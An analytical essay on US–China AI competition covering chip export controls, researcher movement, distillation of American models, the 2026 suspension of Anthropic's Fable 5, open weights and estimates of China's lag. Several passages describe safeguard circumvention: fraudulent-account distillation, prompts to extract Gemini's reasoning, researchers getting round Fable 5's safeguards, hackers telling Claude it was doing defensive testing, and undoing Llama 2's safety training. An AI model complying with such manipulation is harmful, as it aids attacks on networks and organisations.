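Critics often say the controls created the Chinese competitors they were meant to hold back. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips will make China develop its own more effectively. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Huawei executives openly acknowledge that American policy helped turn China towards domestic chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

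China was already seeking self-sufficiency in chips before the controls. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, set a goal of 70% by 2025. The controls mainly changed the behaviour of Chinese customers. A company that could buy Nvidia chips had little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's worse ones. Once it could not rely on Nvidia, it had to, and its orders gave Huawei money and experience. This effect is probably real, but it cannot overcome a lack of chipmaking machines, which explains why Huawei has plenty of customers and still falls further behind Nvidia.

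The critics' argument also applies much better to chips than to the machines that make them. If the United States sells chips but withholds the machines, Chinese companies have less reason to switch to domestic chips, and making those chips gets no easier. But the companies have more computing power in the meantime. Which policy is better therefore depends on whether the next two or three years matter more than the next ten.

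### The H20 and H200

The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed them in July in return for 15% of the sales, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary, quoted by Phenomenal World (2025). On 8 December 2025, the administration also agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20.

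McGuire calculated that three million H200s, about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If China's four biggest internet companies split the chips equally and each put its share in one place, each could have a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest one then operating. The effect of the controls therefore depends heavily on how many exceptions Washington allows.

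But Beijing did not want Chinese companies to buy American chips freely. It had already discouraged them from buying the H20, and Jordamøn wrote in *Two Can Play at That Game* (May 2026) that Beijing was blocking the chips Washington had decided to sell. In his debate with Mallaby, McGuire doubted that any H200s had arrived yet, though he expected some would.

Beijing's refusal of the H20 and its reluctance to accept the H200 are hard to reconcile with the view that China is desperate for chips. McGuire thought Beijing had refused the H20 either to bargain for better chips or because it did not realise how short of chips it was, and he considered bargaining far more likely. The later offer of the H200 fits the bargaining explanation, but Beijing's reluctance to accept it fits less well. Chinese leaders may think a few years of shortage are worth accepting to build a chip industry that Washington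 cannot cut off. If so, their refusal reflects a difference between the government's priorities and those of Chinese developers, and is not evidence that the developers have enough chips.

### What the controls cost American companies

In a 2024 study, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, measured part of the cost to sellers. They compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. After the announcements, the affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, a total loss of some $130 billion in value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell. The suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target, and the economists found little sign that they replaced those customers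 with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

Unlike the evidence about China, this study has a comparison group, so it is better evidence of cause and effect. But most of the controls it covers came before October 2022 and affected many kinds of technology. It also measures harm to American suppliers, not to Chinese AI. Nvidia may currently be losing less than these results suggest, because AI companies elsewhere want more chips than it can make, but the lost Chinese sales would cost it more if that demand weakened.

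Besides reducing sales, the controls led China to retaliate. According to the Cairo Review, China restricted rare earths and other critical minerals, which threatened to stop production at electric-car factories. The Review puts the cost to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but does not explain how it reached that figure.

### Will the shortage get worse?

McGuire expects the controls to hurt more over time, as building a good model takes more chips. He says he was not surprised that DeepSeek could build one in early 2025, because a developer could still do so with relatively few chips. According to figures he cites, the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold each year since 2018. At that rate, a frontier run in 2027 would need almost 18 times as much as one in 2025.

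His own forecasts allow a rough check. In the high case, Huawei's annual output rises fivefold between 2025 and 2027, though its newer chips have slightly less processing power. Its total stock grows faster than its annual output because older chips remain useful, but the number of chips it has made since the start of 2025 would still rise only eight- or ninefold, from 0.8 million to 6.8 million. If training compute keeps growing as it has, Chinese supply will fall behind. Imports and smuggling could fill some of the gap, and a company could spend longer on each training run.

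The argument depends on American companies continuing to expand at this rate, which Graylin doubts. He notes that data centres already hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and thinks another tenfold increase is nearly impossible. He believes better methods now bring larger gains than more chips do, and credits the controls with forcing DeepSeek to find some of those methods. In his account, the company could buy only weakened chips, so it had to learn to calculate with less precise numbers and to build models that use only some of their parameters for each word.

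Scarcity probably made DeepSeek use its chips more efficiently, although researchers elsewhere had invented both techniques. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. Graylin's argument is therefore stronger if there is a limit to how many chips the leading companies can usefully add.

Mallaby claims that the controls have failed, but he disagrees with McGuire less than that suggests. He told The Wire China that they slow China a bit and that he would not give them up without getting something in return. He judges them by what they have achieved so far, which he thinks is a lag of about six months, while McGuire judges them mainly by what he expects them to achieve. McGuire also argues that the controls will become more valuable if American companies restrict access to their best models, because distillation will then be harder. He predicts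 that by 2027 or 2028 China may lack the computing power for a frontier training run of reasonable length. That prediction will soon be testable, unless Washington sells China large numbers of chips first.

### Whether denial costs China's help

McGuire recalls that in 2022 some officials were certain that more computing power would keep producing better AI, while others, perhaps including himself, thought this was only a strong possibility. All of them thought the controls were worth having either way. That is true only if the controls do little harm, and Mallaby believes officials overlooked the harm of losing China's help in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. He thinks an attack by these groups is more likely than one by China.

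McGuire replies that officials did consider working with China and decided against it. In his view, Chinese leaders see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War, so they would not have taken part in good faith. He thinks managing the technology jointly would have been much riskier than keeping a large American lead.

Mallaby bases his more hopeful view partly on an eight-day visit to China in 2026, when he had about 30 conversations about AI and people raised safety without prompting. He admits that this was not a proper survey, and his own translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speed. Mallaby's historical argument is better. The Soviet Union was not trustworthy either, he says, yet the United States reached agreements with it on nuclear weapons because both had an interest in stopping their spread.

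An example from McGuire weakens the idea that Washington had to choose between chip controls and cooperation with China on AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with the Soviet Union on locks that prevent anyone from setting off a stolen nuclear weapon, while the two countries opposed each other on almost everything else. Similar cooperation on AI might be possible with the chip controls in place. In May 2026, when the controls had been in force for more than three years, the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI safety. But resentment of the controls could make an ambitious agreement harder to reach. Mallaby regards them as an act of aggression and says that Chinese leaders can hardly see them otherwise.

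He would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a deal under which both governments review powerful models before release and stop companies from publishing the models' weights. Beijing would probably concede little for this unless the controls still hurt China. Its reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that offering more chips may not be enough. Access to chipmaking machines would probably be worth more to China, but it is also what McGuire and even some critics of the chip bans least want to give up.

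## Case reports on people, data and finished models

Even perfect control of chips would leave other ways to catch up. Researchers can change employers, a follower can collect training data by querying a stronger model, and anyone can copy published weights. Apart from some statistics on where researchers work, most of the evidence on these channels comes from single cases, such as a trial, an accusation or a government order. A single case can show that something is possible but not how common it is, and the companies and officials who report these cases often have a stake in how people interpret them.

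### People

MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, produced the best-known count of AI talent. It covered people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019 and again in 2022. MacroPolo treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field and used the country of their first degree as their country of origin.

| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
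| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The United States kept a bigger lead among the researchers MacroPolo placed in the top 2%. In 2022 it employed 57% of them, and China employed 12%. The tracker probably omits many of the people who matter most for frontier models, because the leading American companies publish little of their best work.

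Graylin and Rosenwasser cite MacroPolo for the claim that more than two-thirds of the top-tier researchers working in the United States trained abroad. That was true in the 2019 count, but the 2022 figure was about 63%. "Trained abroad" also overstates the finding, which covers only first degrees. Many of these researchers then took doctorates in the United States, where they would have learned much of the tacit knowledge that a government might want to contain.

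Most researchers of Chinese origin who work at American institutions seem to stay. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang traced 100 such researchers from the 2019 sample and found that 87 were still at American institutions. This suggests that China's share grew mainly because it trained more researchers and kept more of them at home.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, however, has dropped by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in 2025 alone, according to Stanford's AI Index 2026, as cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. These figures imply that the number moving in 2024 was still about 55% of the 2017 level, so about half of the total fall came in 2025. The latest figure may be too low if people are slow to update the career records that such counts usually rely on. But even a fall half as large would soon affect a country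 that imports most of its top researchers.

China depends less on American training than it used to. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the people named on five DeepSeek papers and found career records for 201 of them. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for just a year. DeepSeek is only one company, but its model did more than any other to change American opinions of Chinese AI, and American visa rules could not have affected most of the people who built it.

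Visa rules influence where people go. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues compared the careers of ethnically Chinese graduate students with those of others as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme and more likely to go to another English-speaking country, so China did not necessarily gain the students the United States lost. Britta Glennon had earlier found that when the United States limited skilled-worker visas, multinational companies hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. The fee came too late to explain much of that year's fall in arrivals, though earlier threats to revoke Chinese students' visas may have contributed.

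Using visas for containment is therefore a bad trade-off. If Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is any guide, keeping out 100 researchers who would have reached the top tier in the United States would stop 13 from leaving with what they had learned, but the country would lose 87 long-term employees. The calculation leaves out that some researchers matter more than others. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, left to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to a senior post at Tencent. One such person may take home more useful knowledge than dozens of recent graduates, but a visa officer can hardly identify future research leaders among thousands of 22-year-olds.

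Many companies can use a researcher's knowledge at once, but they can't all have the researcher's time. Someone who works for an American company is not working for a Chinese one. Hiring researchers therefore denies their work to a competitor and, unlike a ban on chip sales, strengthens the country that does it. Policy can target talent in this sense, but recruitment seems a much better way to do so than exclusion.

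Prosecutors can act against employees who take documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential material about Google's AI chips, and about the software that makes thousands of them work together, into the notes application on his work laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year while planning his own AI company in China.

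The trial is better evidence than most because a defence lawyer could challenge the prosecution's case. It shows that one employee could take a large amount of material from a company with strong security before anyone stopped him. But the prosecutors did not have to show that anybody in China had built something with the files, so the conviction is not evidence of how much the theft helped China.

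Ding left a trail because he copied files, but an engineer who only remembers which experiments failed leaves none and is usually free to take a new job. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Many disputes do not involve China. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking its secrets when he accepted a job at OpenAI.

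China has begun to restrict its own researchers. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. A later case was more public. Meta had agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale, and in April the government blocked it.

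These measures also have a downside for China. A founder who expects to need official permission to sell a company, or even to travel, has a reason to start it in another country. Beijing may accept losing some founders because China has so many engineers. The United States relies on people who chose to come, so it has more to lose by making itself unattractive.

### Data

Most of the text used to train language models comes from huge collections of web pages that anyone can download and a government cannot withhold. Their main limit is size. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the world's stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

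Developers compete more over data made to order, such as the problems and solutions that experts write for reasoning models. Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI companies, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. These collections can leak. After hackers broke into Mercor's systems in spring 2026, Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with the company while it investigated.

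Governments have some control over private records, such as medical files and company documents, which are also scarce. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has limited transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries. It applies to the genomes of more than 100 people, or to the health records of more than 10,000. The rule can keep particular records from reaching those countries, which may help prevent espionage and blackmail. It will do little to stop China from training medical models, because Chinese hospitals have their own records.

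Export controls are awkward to apply to training data. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that data can count as controlled "technology", but usually only if they are necessary to give a listed item its controlled features. Photographs labelled to help a missile find tanks might meet this test, but mathematics problems would not, even if a model trained on them later helped design a missile. Public data are generally exempt. Because exporters send data over the internet rather than through customs, officials may need a forensic audit to discover a transfer.

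A follower that cannot get expert-written data may be able to get a substitute through distillation. In the original form, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal only the text of its replies, so a follower usually has to train the student on that text instead. The follower can also use the stronger model to grade the student's attempts, which replaces some of the work of human experts.

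American developers made detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that people connected with DeepSeek had used disguised routes to get around its restrictions and collect its models' outputs. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic gave the fullest account. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

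| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, the kind of text a follower needs to train a reasoning model.

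The three companies did not immediately answer journalists' questions about this. When the White House made a similar charge against Chinese companies in April, China's embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless. DeepSeek had responded more specifically to an earlier suspicion, in notes published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025. It said that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs to its base model's training data, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since such text is common on the web, but it does not address the later charge about Claude.

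Anthropic can see its own traffic, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for one customer to run thousands of false accounts. But outsiders cannot check how Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies. It also had a motive to publish, since it used the episode to argue for chip controls and to suggest that Chinese progress depends partly on American models. Even if the figures are all correct, they measure only what the companies collected, so we still don't know how much their models improved.

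The benefit from this much data could be small or large. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), all 16 million would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale therefore could not replace basic training. In the later stages of training, however, a small amount of good data can improve a model considerably. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models.

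Those smaller models provide one of the clearest tests of what distillation adds. DeepSeek trained two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Trial-and-error training brought one to a score of 47 on the AIME mathematics competition, while training on R1's examples brought the other to 72.6. R1 itself scored about 80, so the distilled model came close to its teacher without the expensive search for good ways to reason. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of the same Qwen model on only 1,000 problems that Google's Gemini had worked through. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the AIME score from 27 to 50.

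Distillation probably works best in mathematics, because the Qwen models already had considerable mathematical ability that almost any training could bring out, as the experiment with random rewards showed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's replies. Human judges at first thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that they had copied its confident style and little of its knowledge. They improved mainly on tasks like those in the training data. A strong base model thus seems to benefit much more than a weak one, so distillation helps Chinese companies more than it would help a small group starting from nothing.

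Developers use several countermeasures. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of its models' reasoning since releasing its first reasoning model in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they are based, and it has built software to recognise suspicious patterns of questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reportedly begun sharing information about such patterns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported in late November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had also tightened their rules on using outputs to train other companies' models. It gave no evidence of the tighter rules' effect, and terms of service will not deter somebody willing to open thousands of accounts under false names.

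Detection is difficult because a distiller can look like an ordinary customer. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's case averaged fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. Stricter checks would catch more distillers but inconvenience more paying customers, and the surest defence is not to sell the strongest model to the public.

### Finished models

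Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it before any government ordered it to. The company said the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to a select group of companies and agencies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software.

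The main argument for such a limit is that defenders need time. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and defenders need longer to act on what it finds. Anthropic said when it announced the model that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Suppose that software makers and their customers fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, and that other developers need six months to match the model. Only an eighth of the flaws would be left when those developers caught up. On this view even a short lag is worth having, because the aim is to repair a particular set of flaws rather than stay ahead permanently. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that China benefits too, since Chinese users run much of the same software.

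The argument depends on how quickly people fix flaws, and many hospitals and small companies are slow. A newer model may also find flaws that the first one missed. The limit isn't easy to enforce, either. Bloomberg reported within weeks that a few unauthorised people had used Mythos Preview, apparently through one of Anthropic's outside contractors. But they had access only to the service, not a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could shut them out.

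On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking, went on general sale. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. Two days later Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and sells its models, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials.

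On 12 June, by Axios' account, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. it received the letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the danger in any detail. By about 10 p.m. users everywhere had lost access. The order was meant to protect American networks, but it also briefly cut off the Glasswing partners, who were defending those networks by using Mythos 5 to repair their systems.

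The order went further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered model weights but not the models themselves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was new in treating the model itself as a controlled technology and letting someone use it over the internet as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. One legal basis for the order was a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks that concern had some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

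The two sides disagree about whether there was an emergency. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. It also reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order kept nothing from foreign hackers that they did not already have.

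This is a company's account of its own product, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. However, Anthropic had given her the report, and Amazon has not published it. The government's side comes mostly from unnamed people. One told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration first, to make sure the government's own security was ready.

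That worry was reasonable even if this particular report was weak. Tech Policy Press writes that officials suspected groups in China could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an earlier, similar case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing and left an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work to it. They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time, but that restriction had not kept the hackers out.

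The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). His letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

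Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models and quick warnings about misuse. Cybersecurity News reports that the June letter listed Anthropic's promises as a reason for lifting the controls, and that the Commerce Department kept the right to bring them back. The order may therefore have mattered more for bargaining with an American company than for keeping a model from foreigners. One person told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing system, because no company would now risk defying the White House. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

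The immediate damage abroad was modest because Anthropic's other models stayed available and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable 5. EGDF, which represents European game developers, complained that studios had to adapt overnight. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of getting an offer. None of these reports quantifies the harm.

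The political reaction was stronger. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected calls from across Europe for AI that no foreign government could switch off. It is too early to say whether they will lead to anything. The European Commission had published its own plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States could deny other countries the GPS signal was enough to make Europe, a close ally, pay for its own system. But Europe took well over a decade to build it, and GPS, unlike AI models, was not being replaced by a much better version every few months.

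Foreign customers can switch to another supplier much sooner than their governments can build one. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat three new models as responses to the order: GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government based on Alibaba's Qwen, and one from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which advertised it as free of export-control risk. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June.

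Nobody can train a model with 753 billion parameters overnight, so the order can have affected only when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how it advertised the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, to about 61% of traffic among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June. OpenRouter's customers also like to compare prices, and many large companies buy directly from a developer instead. The figures show that an alternative was ready when the order came, which is important, but not that the order drove customers to it.

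Critics of the order had other objections too. Chatham House argues that stopping a model just before its release does not slow development of the next one, and that shutting out allied governments and foreign safety institutes makes it harder to prepare for a shared crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves the government to improvise with export rules. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law. These objections concern how the government acted, and they don't settle whether a narrower order that exempted allies and gave reasons would have been worthwhile.

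### Published weights

The government could cut off access to Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic had kept the weights, but it could not have done the same to GLM-5.2, because Z.ai had published them. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, and the licence lets anyone use and pass on copies. A developer that regrets publishing a model can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

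This also applies to leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Anthropic also limited access to a chosen group, but people used its model on servers under Anthropic's control. Meta handed out copies, so a single recipient who broke the rules could permanently defeat its limit.

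Whoever runs a model for others can also watch for misuse. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using its servers, and it could close their accounts. Nobody would have seen them if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. Safeguards in open-weight models are also easy to remove. In 2023 two groups of researchers reported that they could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

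Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model before they publish it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject after they trained it on 300 million tokens of such text, though it could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method suits knowledge that developers can separate from other knowledge. It would be hard to apply to hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned most of what it needs to break it.

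The benefits of publishing are just as hard to take back, which is why many foreign buyers want open weights. They can inspect the model, adapt it and keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban on Fable and Mythos made open weights more attractive. Running a model of this size takes a lot of hardware, though, so a country without enough chips would still depend on someone else's data centres.

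The supply of new open models depends heavily on China. The opinion piece *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that companies must already pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the Chinese public, and more than 700 had registered by the end of 2025. Compliance Week expects that Beijing could extend these rules to exports with only a few additions.

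Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 two days after Jamison's article appeared and said it would publish the weights within the month, so any such policy had not yet stopped the largest releases. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest Beijing might change its mind if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. If it did, countries that rely on Chinese weights as insurance against the United States would lose only later models and keep those they had already downloaded, but those would become less useful as attackers and competitors moved on to better ones.

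## Measurements of how long a lead in AI lasts

A downloaded model loses value as the leading models improve, and several groups now try to measure how far ahead the leaders are. Most of their 2026 estimates of the lag fall between three and ten months. The estimates differ partly because they measure two different lags. One is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. It affects how soon a terrorist or a small company can run today's best capabilities without anyone's permission. The other is how far Chinese models trail American ones, which chip controls are supposed to increase. The two lags are nearly the same now because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They would diverge if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing weights, or if an American company published its best model.

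### Open models and closed models

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model and found the most recent day on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than it. The lag was the time between the two days.

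The "not clearly better" standard favors the open models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. An open model that is probably worse can meet this standard. When they required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

The average gap in scores, 8 points, supports the longer figure. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the leaders take about seven months to gain 8 points. If catching up means performing equally well, six or seven months is a better reading of Epoch's data than four.

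*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind a machine-learning test called WeirdML, measures the time between the first closed model reaching a target score and the first open model reaching it. It covers 17 tests, each with a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several targets in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

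The team found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference from mid-2024 on.

This method measures only leads that have ended, so the team leaves out any target that no open model has reached yet. The result measures the age of the closed models that open models have just matched, but not how long today's closed models will stay ahead.

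### China and the United States

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

The American government makes its own estimates. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. It adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each test question a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

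1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then draws a trend line through the abilities of the leading American models and finds when that line passed the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

CAISI used the method again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

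CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so tests of the same models by a foreign agency, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), are a useful check. AISI measured only hacking ability. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI had tested through most of 2025.

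AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4 Pro. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a real attacker does.

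### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests probably matters most. On the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed itself to a set of tests before seeing the results, found a lag four times as long. Its scores for GLM-5.2 show where such differences come from:

| Test (% score) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
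|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Repairing public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| Exploiting browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

All three models score too close to the maximum on the first two tests to tell which is ahead. The gap appears on harder tasks, and it is especially wide on a private test whose questions no developer could have trained on.

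One explanation is that followers train towards the public tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, however, this is standard practice across the industry, and many companies buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on. Chinese companies may do it more, or American ones may have more varied data from paying customers. Either way, the lag on ordinary work could be longer than even the private tests suggest. As some evidence of this, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs, a task few developers can have trained for.

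Some private tests may exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. To rule this out, CAISI ran the models on hardware it rented and reproduced some of the developers' published scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

Testers must also decide what to do when no American model has exactly the Chinese model's score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that matching the Chinese model to the next American model above or below biases the result in one direction or the other, and prefers to fit a smooth trend, as CAISI does.

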